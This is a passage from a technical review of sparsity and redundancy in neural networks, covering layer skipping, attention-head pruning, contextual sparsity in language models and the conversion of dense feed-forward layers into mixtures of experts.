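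The main theorem concerns networks with neither residual connections nor feed-forward layers. Averaging over positions makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and similar vectors lead to more even averaging in the next layer. If r measures how much the vectors differ, one layer reduces it to at most a constant times r³. With a constant of 1, a difference of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two, and less than 0.00000001 after three. After a few layers, every position holds practically the same vector. Dong and colleagues saw this collapse when they removed the residual connections from three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet. Residual connections create short paths with few averaging steps, which can keep the vectors distinct.

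They also tested the paths separately, in six-layer networks trained to memorise random labels, sort letters or find the outer points of a set. They added up the outputs of randomly chosen paths of the same length and ignored all others. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. On these small tasks, the transformer resembled an ensemble of shallow networks, much as Veit and colleagues had claimed for image classifiers.

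None of these experiments measures how much of the network a particular input needs. The 12 paths of length one in the example use all 12 heads, and Dong and colleagues did not choose the paths based on the input. Their results support the claim that long chains of heads contribute little, but they don't show that each input leaves most mechanisms unused.

### What an averaged error hides

The deletion experiments have a similar limitation. Veit and colleagues deleted the same blocks for every image and averaged the error over all images, so several very different networks could give the same results. Some blocks might be useless for every image. Every block might shift the scores of every image slightly, so that deleting one changes the answer only when the top scores are close. Or each block might be essential for a few images and irrelevant to the rest.

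Suppose each of the 54 blocks is vital to a different 1% of the images. Deleting one block would raise the error by one percentage point, which is hard to see on a graph. Deleting ten would raise it from about 6% to 16%, not far from the 20% in the experiment. Such a network would use its blocks sparsely, but we cannot tell from the average error whether a network works this way or whether every block works a little on every image.

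The experiment does show static redundancy, but only on a small scale. Almost any single block can be removed for all images with little loss of performance, but removing twenty together causes a larger loss. Even when removing one block has little effect, this does not prove that the block was unused, because later blocks may partly compensate for its removal, as in the self-repair of language models.

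One could learn more by recording which images change class after each deletion and comparing the lists. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran a related test on borderline images, those for which a change of less than 10% in probability would make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. In a 110-layer network, each of the last five blocks corrected a considerable share of the remaining borderline errors, while overall accuracy hardly moved. When they applied the last block 20 extra times, with its output scaled down, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, though there were only about 51 such images. Late blocks therefore determine the answer for very few images, and these seem to be alike in being close calls rather than in having content that a specialised block would handle.

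*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) summarises earlier work that found large language models similarly robust. Lad and colleagues found that skipping layers or swapping neighbouring ones did little harm, except at the two ends of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of the layers without significantly lowering the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although performance on mathematics suffered.

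The same layers were removed for every input, so the MMLU result shows static redundancy again, on a much larger scale. The exception for mathematics might mean that the removed layers serve some inputs and not others, but it could also arise because a worked solution requires many correct tokens in a row, while a multiple-choice answer requires only one correct letter. If removing the layers caused a fatal mistake on 1% of tokens, the model would still answer 99% of one-token questions as before, but would complete only about 37% of 100-token solutions without such a mistake.

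### Choosing the layers for each input

Better evidence comes from networks that can skip different parts for different inputs. An early example is the highway network, a relative of the residual network with learned gates. Each layer computes y = H(x)·T(x) + x·(1 − T(x)), where H(x) is a new value for each unit and the gate T(x) lies between 0 and 1. A unit keeps its old value when its gate is 0 and takes the new one when its gate is 1. Greff and colleagues report, from earlier work by the same group, that a single input often opened only a few gates, but the gates' average activity over all inputs was not concentrated in a few. Different inputs therefore opened different gates, as sparse use requires. These networks had gates from the start, so the result may not hold for networks without them.

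Skipping schemes for language models, whose usual aim is to save computation, differ in how finely they choose:

- Fixed schemes always skip the same layers, for example the first few or one in every several. *AdaSkip* (2025) warns that such schemes can drop important layers.
- Early exit stops at some layer once the prediction looks certain enough, so it can skip only the last layers.
- Per-token routing decides at every layer whether to process each token. With L layers and N tokens, that takes L·N decisions.
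- *VALSE* (2026) proposes a middle course, which estimates the difficulty of a whole input from the first few layers and then keeps any subset of the layers.

A method that can skip different layers for different inputs does not always do so. *LayerRoute* (2026) adds a router to each of the 24 layers of a language model. The routers settled at values that always run layers 0–7 and 17–23 and skip layers 8–16. If that holds for all inputs, the nine skipped layers are static redundancy and could be pruned.

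*What Layers When* (2025) reports that the choice of which layers to skip varies between tokens. It adds gates to an already trained model and trains them to stay mostly closed while preserving the quality of the predictions. After this training, the early layers did more computation on punctuation and the start-of-text marker, and the deeper layers did more on content words. Since the training rewarded skipping, this pattern may partly come from the gates rather than the original model.

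Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate sequence of layers for each question, skipping or repeating layers without changing the weights. They found a shorter sequence that still gave the right answer for more than 75% of the questions the intact model got right, and a sequence that corrected the answer for more than 60% of those it got wrong. With skipping alone, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 27.8% to 75.4%.

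But the search tried many sequences and used the answer key to reward those that gave the correct answer, so some successes must be luck. ARC questions usually have four options, so 27.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. If ten sequences each produced an independent random answer, at least one would be correct 94% of the time. Luck is less plausible on mathematics problems, where an 8-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions rose from 10.0% to 44.2% on the easiest level with skipping alone. Li and colleagues show that shorter sequences exist for many inputs, but not that the model could select them or that they reproduce what it normally computes. Sparse use would also require that no single shortened sequence did equally well on all questions.

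### Whether harder inputs use more layers

If language models used their layers selectively, hard problems might need more layers than easy ones. Csordás and colleagues looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten school mathematics problems and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. Skipping second-half layers only for earlier tokens hardly changed the predictions for later tokens. Late layers thus seem to refine the current prediction, mostly without building on each other. This resembles the refinement that Greff and colleagues described in image classifiers.

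They then calculated an average layer number, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. With 20 examples per level, this average did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. For the effects of skipping a layer, they took the largest value over positions and prompts, because some layers might be needed only rarely. This maximum does not show whether a layer is vital to one prompt or to all of them.

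*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One measure is the layer at which contributions, on average, stop opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, this happened at 69% of the depth on everyday sentence completion and at 73% on both school and competition mathematics. Another measure is the layer at which the model's five most likely next tokens begin to overlap with its final five. This happened at 97%, 94% and 95% of the depth on the same three tasks. Neither measure clearly increased with difficulty.

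The measures give widely different estimates of how much of the depth is effective, and Hu and colleagues call them somewhat unstable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, a third measure put the effective depth at layer 20 for sentence completion, layer 1 for school mathematics and layer 24 for competition mathematics. The fixed depth may also come from how these models learned. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics alone and found that later steps of a calculation used more layers, but they examined only four problems.

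Averages over a task can also hide differences between tokens. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), models settle on function words such as "the" and "of" in early layers, but need later layers for content words, recalled facts and reasoning. Easy and hard problems both contain a mixture of such tokens, so they could use the same average depth even if individual tokens need different depths.

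Depth is a coarse measure of which parameters an input uses, because two inputs could both need every layer but rely on different heads and neurons within each one.

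## Removing and selecting attention heads

Two inputs that need the same layer may still need different attention heads within it. Heads are easy to remove because each one adds its own term to the residual stream. Two studies from 2019 removed the same heads for every input and found that translation models could do without many of them. Later studies chose the heads separately for each token, which more directly tests whether different inputs use different parts.

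### Masks and gradients

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head h a mask ξₕ that multiplies the head's output. An attention layer with n heads then adds

ξ₁·Att₁(x) + ξ₂·Att₂(x) + … + ξₙ·Attₙ(x)

to the stream, where Attₕ(x) is the output of head h on input x. A mask of 0 ablates the head.

They tried this on two trained models. The first translates English into French, with an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. The encoder and decoder each use self-attention, and the decoder also attends to the encoder. Each of these three kinds of attention has six layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288. The second model is BERT, which has 144 heads. They had trained it to judge how one sentence relates logically to another.

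Michel and colleagues removed one encoder head at a time from a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 removals significantly changed the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and four of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 points from the intact model's 36.05. One of the eight may well be a false positive, because 96 tests at the 1% significance level they used would produce about one by chance.

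Most layers could lose every head but the best one, as long as the other layers stayed intact. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where removing the other heads lowered the score by 13.56 points.

Removing heads from many layers at once is a harsher test, since several heads may be able to cover for each other. There are far too many combinations of 288 heads to try, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the loss L is to each mask:

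Iₕ = average over inputs of |∂L/∂ξₕ|.

Because the mask multiplies the head's output, the chain rule gives this slope as Attₕ(x)·∂L/∂Attₕ(x), the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss at that output. For example, if a head outputs (2, 1) and the gradient there is (0.3, −0.2), the slope is 2·0.3 − 1·0.2 = 0.4. If the loss were linear in the mask, removing this head would lower the loss by 0.4.

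The absolute value matters because a slope of 0.4 on one input and −0.4 on another would otherwise average to zero, even though the head has an effect on both. But like the average error in the residual-block experiments, the score cannot distinguish a head that strongly affects a few inputs from one that slightly affects them all. A slope of 1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest gives the same score as a slope of 0.01 on every input. Like any gradient test, the score also misses interchangeable parts.

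Michel and colleagues then removed heads in order of this score, 10% at a time, without retraining. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT, about 58 heads in each case, before performance suffered, and it dropped sharply after that. The effect depended on which of the three kinds of attention they removed heads from. The translation model still scored around 30 with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, but it failed completely when they removed more than 60% of the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder.

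Some heads become dispensable during training. After the first two passes through the training data, removing heads from a smaller German-to-English model lowered its performance in proportion to the number removed, so most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score.

### Pruning with learned gates

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used training to choose which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every sentence. Ideally, the training loss would penalize the number of open gates, but gradient descent can't minimize that number directly because it jumps when a gate closes and is constant everywhere else.

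Their solution was to make the gates random during training. Each gate has its own distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, which they stretch slightly past both ends. They then cut off whatever falls outside, so a gate has a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. The sum of the gates' probabilities of being non-zero changes smoothly and can replace the count:

loss = translation loss + λ·(P(g₁ ≠ 0) + P(g₂ ≠ 0) + …).

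If three gates have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being open, for example, the penalty is 1.5λ. A larger λ closes more gates. By the end of training, almost every gate was nearly always open or nearly always closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed.

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained English-to-Russian model whose encoder has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. They continued to train the encoder together with the gates, but froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of the encoder's heads. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. In a model trained on film and television subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, removing 44 of the 48 lowered it by 0.25.

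They had already looked for heads with recognisable roles in the intact model. A positional head attends most to the same relative position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head links words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common distance between such words. For verbs and their objects, the best head was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the rule. One head in the first layer mostly attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

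These heads were pruned last. An encoder pruned to 17 heads still had at least one head for every role. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammar as well. A role can therefore survive the removal of its original head, which is a reason not to treat a head as a fixed unit with one job.

### Why the two studies reach different fractions

Michel and colleagues could remove 20% of the translation model's heads, while Voita and colleagues removed 38 of 48, or 79%. Much of the difference comes from which heads they counted, since the 79% covers only the encoder. Both studies found that encoder self-attention tolerates pruning better than attention from the decoder to the encoder. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention, they removed 69 of 144 heads, or 48%, with no loss in BLEU (29.62, compared with 29.6 for the full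 model).

The remaining difference, 20% against 48%, is most likely because Voita's model continued to train while it lost heads, so the heads that were left could adapt. Roles moved between heads, which shows that they did adapt. Training with gates also selects a set of heads that works well together, whereas a gradient score measures the importance of each head with all the others in place. The models also differ in their number of heads, their training data and the language they translate into. Neither study separates these causes.

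Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the reduced numbers of heads. A model with 75 heads reached 29.47 BLEU, and one with 26 reached 28.41. Translation therefore doesn't need many heads, even if a model with 144 uses more of them. Pruning with further training measures how many heads the task needs. Pruning without further training comes closer to measuring what a network uses, because it tests how many heads that particular trained network can lose.

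Both studies removed the same heads for every sentence, so the results are evidence of static redundancy. They don't show whether different sentences use different surviving heads. Michel and colleagues compared datasets from different domains and found that the effects of removing each head correlated at above 0.5, so the most important heads in one domain tended to be the most important in the other. A head's importance is thus partly fixed, although averaging over a dataset could hide differences between individual sentences.

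Static redundancy can also affect only part of a head. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose attention pattern hardly changes with the input. Halfway through training a language model with 124 million parameters, they replaced the patterns of 25% of the heads with fixed averages. This raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, by 0.77%. A head with a fixed pattern still averages the current input's value vectors, but it no longer needs its query and key matrices, which are half of its weights.

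After the same amount of training, removing these heads did more harm than fixing their patterns, so the heads were still contributing to the model's performance. In longer runs, removing heads according to Michel's gradient score gave better results than fixing patterns. A head can therefore be useful even if its attention pattern is the same on every input, and the pattern of a removable head may vary.

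### Choosing heads for each token

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, proposed that a language model needs only a small set of heads and neurons for any given input, and that the set depends on the input. They call this contextual sparsity, and it is essentially what sparse use means. They tested it on OPT, a family of language models, using versions with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters. The test takes two passes:

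1. Run the whole model on an input and record which heads and neurons produce large outputs, measured by the length of the output vector.
2. Run the same input again with only the recorded heads and neurons, and compare the results.

The two passes led to similar predictions or similar task performance, even though the second left out up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons for a given token. Liu and colleagues put the total left out at about 85% of the weights in these layers. Leaving out 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons would remove 90% of the weights, because the feed-forward layers hold twice as many weights as the attention layers. The lower total suggests that 80% and 95% are upper values rather than typical ones.

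This joint ablation removes all the other heads and neurons at once, so it does not show that the output would be preserved if only some of them were removed. Output size is also a crude guide to importance, because two large outputs can cancel. A better selection method might find even smaller sets, so the result is conservative.

The two-pass test saves no computation, because it has to run the full model first. Deja Vu therefore adds a small two-layer network to each block to predict which heads or neurons will have large outputs. To train these predictors, Liu and colleagues ran the full model on 500 samples of web text and labelled each head and neuron by whether its output was above or below a threshold. The predictors work one layer ahead, so they don't delay the model. They can do this because the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next. In the largest model, the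 cosine similarity between the activations of neighbouring layers is about 0.99 from the second layer on.

A head skipped for one token may be used for a later token, and it then needs keys and values for all earlier positions. Deja Vu saves the earlier token's activations and computes the missing keys and values from them when the head is next used. A head that is skipped for one prediction may therefore still process that token later, to help compute another prediction.

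The predictors are less accurate than a full first pass, so the model can skip less:

| How the set is chosen | Heads skipped | Neurons skipped | Heads and neurons together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full first pass | up to 80% | up to 95% | about 85% of weights |
| Predictors, OPT-175B | about 50% | 85% | about 75% of weights |

The 50% and 85% figures come from separate tests, each of which ran the other kind of layer in full. At 75%, average accuracy across tasks had not yet dropped, and the model generated text about twice as fast as with optimised standard software. In BLOOM, a language model with a different activation function, Liu and colleagues skipped 50% of the heads but only 30% of the neurons.

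Liu and colleagues also checked whether the selection changes between inputs, which these percentages don't show. They report that different examples use different sets of heads, so one example may skip a head that another uses. They also found that choosing a set for each input in context gives a better balance of accuracy and computation than a static selection. Choosing from the current word alone reduced accuracy even when the model skipped only 50%. These comparisons are better evidence of sparse use than the success of the predictors, which would also do well if the same heads always had large outputs.

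The heads that the model can skip often spread their attention evenly. In an example where the next word should be "Truck", two heads attended strongly to "like" and "shipping", while a third attended to everything about equally, and the prediction did not depend on the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that evenly spread heads capture no important relation between tokens. The experiment with fixed patterns is a reason to be cautious about this explanation, because many of the heads it replaced also had diffuse attention, and removing them was worse than keeping them with a constant pattern.

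### Processing many inputs together

Servers usually process many requests in a batch, loading each weight once and using it for all of them. They can skip a weight only if no request in the batch needs it. If each request used an independently chosen 5% of the neurons, for example, 64 requests would together use 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, of them.

Liu and colleagues found that the number of heads and neurons in use grew less than proportionally with batch size. They take this as a sign that some heads and neurons are used by many inputs and others by few. Slower growth alone is weak evidence for that, because inputs that selected heads independently would also share some of them. If each input picked 20% of the heads at random, four inputs would together use about 59% of them, compared with 80% if growth were proportional.

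*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) found that the saving from skipping neurons shrinks as batches grow, but the saving from skipping heads does not. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and reading them takes much of the time when texts are long and batches are large. Because each request has its own stored keys and values, the computer can skip a head's for one request even when other requests use that head. With this method, models generated text up to 2.2 times as fast.

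This result shows less than it seems to about which parameters an input uses. Shrestha and colleagues still compute the queries, keys and values of every head for every token, because a later token might select a head that the current one skips. The saving that remains with batching is in stored data, and it does not come from leaving the weights of unused heads out of the computation.

Their accuracy tests are more relevant. In each layer, they kept the heads with the largest outputs and set the others to zero. Keeping 30% of the heads raised perplexity by 5% in OPT-66B but by 37.4% in OPT-6.7B, so the larger model needed a smaller share of its heads. They then trained a small router to predict which heads would have the largest outputs, and used it in every layer except the first, where they kept all the heads. Average accuracy over nine tasks fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points in five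 models, with between 30% and 62.5% of the heads or groups of heads active. In this test, they also skipped neurons in the two OPT models.

Accuracy fell much more on some tasks than on average. When Llama 2 7B used half of its heads, its accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 41.8% to 35.6%. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, it fell from 62.8% to 55.2%, while accuracy on everyday physical reasoning hardly changed. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more heads, and suggest letting the number vary between inputs. Their router always selects the same number of heads in a layer for every token, so it cannot show how many an easy token would need.

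They also counted how often each head was selected across 100,000 tokens in OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. Some heads were selected far more often than others, but in most layers the counts were fairly even. A fixed selection would have given some heads a count of 100,000 and the others zero, so the selection changes between tokens. That could be because several heads are nearly interchangeable, and only a comparison with a fixed set of the same size would rule this out.

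### Heads that are idle on most inputs

A head can do nothing on an input even though the model has no switch for turning heads off. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. This token's value vector is often close to zero, which makes the head's output close to zero too.

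Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways to detect inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Each method scores every head on the current input and sets heads whose scores pass a threshold to zero. The best method for most models compares the average length of a head's output with the average in its layer. On average, the models could lose more than 12% of their heads while keeping their MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average, because an inactive head can also spread its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors.

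The 12% is far below the 80% in Deja Vu, but the two tests use different criteria. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues switch a head off for a whole input, which contains five worked examples and the question, so the head's output must be small on average over a long text. Deja Vu requires a small output only for the current token. MMLU also seems to require more heads than most tasks, judging by the drop in Llama 2.

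The set of idle heads can change with every input, but the 12% average doesn't show whether it does. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Guo and colleagues set three heads of Llama 2 7B to zero, one at a time. They found that zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text could affect the loss on text from GitHub, a site for sharing program code. This is the pattern we would expect from sparse use, but the experiment covers only three heads and two kinds of text.

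Newer methods for models that handle both images and text also select heads token by token. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) selects every head that puts at least 20% of its attention on the image, or at least 20% on the question and its answer options. In the layers where the method operates, this rule selects an average of 8–19% of the heads at each step. The method edits the selected heads but leaves the others running, so these figures do not estimate how many heads a token needs.

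*VisHead-Spec* (2026) compares fixed and variable use of attention heads in a small model that drafts text about an image for a larger model to check. In one version, the same four heads read the image for every token. In the other, a learned router decides for each token whether those heads may read the image. The router brought no improvement, and the larger model accepted less of the drafted text. Using the same heads for every token was good enough here, although the router could only switch all four on or off together and could not choose different heads for different tokens.

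## Inactive neurons and conversion to mixtures of experts

The neurons of a feed-forward layer are much smaller units than attention heads. In a layer with ReLU, an inactive neuron contributes nothing, so one can identify exactly which weights an input leaves unused, without choosing a tolerance.

### The weights of an inactive neuron

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, write the feed-forward layer as

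F(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

Here x is a row of numbers, so each neuron has one column of W₁ and one row of W₂. Let wᵢ be neuron i's column, cᵢ its bias and vᵢ its row. The layer is then a sum with one term per neuron:

F(x) = b₂ + ReLU(x·w₁ + c₁)v₁ + ReLU(x·w₂ + c₂)v₂ + …

If x·wᵢ + cᵢ is zero or negative, ReLU turns it into 0, so the whole term is 0. The row vᵢ could then contain any numbers without changing the output. The column wᵢ could change too, as long as the sum stays at or below zero.

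One can remove inactive neurons fully or partly, in any combination, and the layer's output stays exactly the same, because multiplying wᵢ and cᵢ by a number between 0 and 1 cannot make a negative sum positive. The next layer then receives its usual input, so the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Inactive neurons therefore pass even the strictest ablation test. Some active neurons may pass it too, because their contributions may be tiny or cancelled by another neuron's, so the number of active neurons is an upper limit on how many the input needs.

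As a small case, take a layer with two input dimensions, four neurons, two output dimensions and no biases:

| Neuron | Column of W₁ | Row of W₂ | x·w for x = (2, 1) | x·w for x = (1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (3, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (5, 5) | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | (1, −3) | (2, −4) | −1 | −5 |

For the input (2, 1), only neurons 1 and 3 are active, and the output is 1·(3, 0) + 2·(−1, 1) = (1, 2). Those two neurons have eight of the layer's 16 weights, so the other eight are irrelevant to this input. The input (1, 2) also uses eight weights, but they belong to neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 4 is inactive for both inputs, though an input of (1, 0) would activate it.

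The saving is larger in real layers. The base version of T5, a family of text-to-text models, has 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, so the layer has about 4.7 million. After training, an average of 2.7% of the neurons are active, and they have about 127,000 of these weights.

Unused weights are harder to skip than to count, because determining that a neuron is inactive requires multiplying x by its column of W₁, which is half the computation. Skipping that half too requires a predictor that takes little compute to identify the inactive neurons, as in Deja Vu.

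### How sparsity develops

Zhang and colleagues counted active neurons in T5 models, which use ReLU. On the models' original training task, filling in missing words, an average input activated 4.18% of the neurons in a model with 60 million parameters and 1.52% in one with 3 billion. Fine-tuning the larger model on other tasks raised its share to between 1.79% and 2.46%.

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, tracked the share of active neurons during training. About half of T5-Base's neurons were active at the start, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. By the end, the average was 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12.0%. An image classifier trained with ReLU in place of GELU ended at 6.3%.

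These averages do not rule out static redundancy, so Li and colleagues checked individual neurons in T5-Base on 409,600 tokens. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons were active less than 10% of the time, but every neuron was active at least occasionally, the least active on around 0.001% of the tokens, or about four. This indicates sparse use, with each input activating a small share of the neurons, although some neurons might still be interchangeable.

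Larger models had a smaller percentage of their neurons active. In a T5 model with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, which was not true of any layer in the shallower versions. Widening the layers lowered the percentage of neurons active per input but raised the number.

Sparsity also appeared when there was nothing meaningful to learn. Li and colleagues trained some image classifiers on random labels and others on images of random pixels. In every layer of these networks, fewer than 10% of the neurons were active. They also trained a network on an endless stream of random images with random labels, so that it could not memorise them. In some middle layers, 10–20% of the neurons were active, still far below the initial 50%.

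They suspect that training itself is the cause, and prove part of this for the first steps of training. Suppose the output is f = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, where the pᵢ are the positive activations and the vᵢ are random rows with mean zero. For a target y and the loss ½‖f − y‖², the slope of the loss with respect to pᵢ is vᵢ·(f − y). If the rows are uncorrelated with each other and with y, every term in this product averages to zero except pᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive, so gradient descent tends to lower pᵢ. An active neuron at first adds only noise to the output, and lowering its activation reduces the error from that noise. The proof no longer applies once the rows start adapting to the targets.

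Random labels contain no separate jobs to learn, so a network trained on them can become sparse without dividing jobs among its neurons. Sparse use alone therefore doesn't show that a network has divided into parts.

### MoEfication

Zhang and colleagues used this sparsity to turn a dense feed-forward layer into a mixture of experts without adding to its weights or changing them, apart from adding a small router. The method has three steps:

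1. Divide the layer's neurons into k experts of equal size.
2. Build a router that gives each expert a score for the current input.
3. Run only the n experts with the highest scores and add up their outputs.

Dividing the layer's neurons into experts doesn't change the output, because the layer sums its neurons' contributions and they can be added in any order. Selecting all k experts therefore gives the original output. The only error comes from active neurons in experts that the router doesn't select.

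The first way to group the neurons uses their weights. It treats each column of W₁ as a point and applies a version of k-means clustering that puts nearby points into groups of equal size. Neurons with similar columns respond to similar inputs, so they should often be active together.

The alternative measures directly how often neurons are active together. For each pair of neurons, it multiplies their activations on every input where both are positive and adds up the products. In the small layer above, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) give neurons 1 and 3 a total of 1·2 = 2, neurons 2 and 3 a total of 1·4 = 4, and every other pair 0. A partitioning algorithm divides the neurons into groups so that the totals for pairs split between groups have the smallest possible sum. With two experts of two neurons each, the groups would be {2, 3} and {1, 4}. The input (1, 2) would need only one expert, but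 (2, 1) would still need both.

Zhang and colleagues gave each expert 32 neurons, so the number of experts, k, was the number of neurons divided by 32, which ranged from 64 to 512 in the T5 models. Smaller experts would require more computation for routing, while larger ones would contain more inactive neurons that the computer has to process anyway.

For the router, they trained a small two-layer network to predict the sum of the positive activations in each expert. They used about 500,000 input vectors per layer, and training took several minutes. For comparison, they calculated these sums exactly by running the whole layer first. This "ground-truth" router saves no computation, but it shows roughly how well a perfect router would do.

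The experiments covered T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters and three main tasks: judging whether a review is positive (SST-2), judging how two sentences relate logically (MNLI) and answering questions about a passage (RACE). With 10–30% of the feed-forward parameters, the converted models kept over 95% of their performance. The largest model kept nearly 98% on SST-2 and MNLI with 10% of its neurons, whereas the smallest needed 30–40% for the same result. RACE, the hardest task, required more experts.

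On a wider set of language tasks, the 700-million-parameter T5-Large lost an average of 1.5 points when it used 20% of its neurons, chosen by a trained router. The ground-truth router reduced this loss to 0.3 points, so most of the loss came from imperfect routing rather than from using too few neurons. A little further training of W₂ and b₂ also reduced the loss to 0.3 points.

### How much the grouping matters

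If neurons form natural groups, a grouping based on the network should do much better than a random one. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with T5-Large, again using 20% of the neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Grouping | Router | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (full model) | none | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | ground truth | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
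| Similar weights | ground truth | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Active together | ground truth | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar weights | trained | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Active together | trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

With the ground-truth router, random groups did almost as well as the others, which is surprising because they scatter the active neurons widely. On RACE, an average input activates about 2% of T5-Large's neurons. Random grouping would put at least one of these in about 1 − 0.98³² = 48% of the experts. Selecting 20% of the experts must then leave out many active neurons, but accuracy on RACE fell by only 1.3 points, so many active neurons seem to matter little for the answer.

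Grouping made more difference with the trained router, where grouping neurons that are active together improved accuracy over random groups by 1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points on the three tasks. One likely reason is that a router can more easily predict the total activity of 32 neurons when they respond to similar inputs. There is thus some regularity in which neurons are active together, but a conversion can succeed without finding natural groups, because most of its success comes from choosing a set of neurons for each input.

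The choice of experts is also partly the same for all inputs. In the smallest T5 model, the router selected 20% of the experts for each SST-2 input, choosing some more than 80% of the time and others less than 10%. Zhang and colleagues also permanently deleted small weights, which lowered performance much more than conversion did. Keeping one fixed set of experts for every input would have been a closer control.

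### Training for sparsity

Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, changed three things in MoEfication and called the result D2DMoE. They group neurons by their weights, as before, but first train the model to be sparser. To do so, they add a penalty to the training loss:

(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …),

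where the aᵢ are the activations in one layer, and average it over layers. The penalty works as a smooth count of active neurons. Three equal activations give 9/3 = 3, and a single one gives 1. Activations of 2 and 1 give 9/5 = 1.8, because the smaller one counts for less. For GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, this took about a billion tokens of extra training, less than 1% of the original amount.

The second change is that the router predicts the length of each expert's output vector instead of the sum of its activations. Large activations can have a small effect if the matching rows of W₂ are small. In the four-neuron layer, the input (1, 2) gives neuron 2 an activation of 1 and neuron 3 an activation of 4. Their contributions are (5, 5) and (−4, 4), with lengths of about 7.1 and 5.7. If each neuron were an expert, MoEfication's router would rank neuron 3 above neuron 2, although neuron 2 contributes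 more.

Finally, the number of experts can vary. D2DMoE runs every expert whose predicted output length is at least a fraction τ of the largest. With τ = 0.2, it runs two experts if the predicted lengths are 10, 6, 1 and 0.5, and all four if they are 5, 5, 4 and 2. The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens and layers, so running a fixed number of experts would waste computation on some tokens and leave out active experts on others.

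Szatkowski and colleagues compared the two methods on image classification, emotion recognition in text and language modelling, giving both methods the same amount of training data. D2DMoE performed better for the same amount of computation in all of these tests, and cut computation by up to 60% with little loss in performance. The difference was particularly large for Gemma-2B, where MoEfication failed. They attribute this failure to a few extremely large activations, which made MoEfication's router unreliable.

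On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, D2DMoE kept 98.69% of Gemma's accuracy with 70% of the computation, compared with 92.15% for MoEfication. With half the computation, D2DMoE kept 94.34% and MoEfication kept 75.40%. With a tenth of the computation, D2DMoE kept 90.89%, but Gemma's original accuracy was 68.40%, so the converted model scored only about 62%, roughly what it would get by always answering yes.

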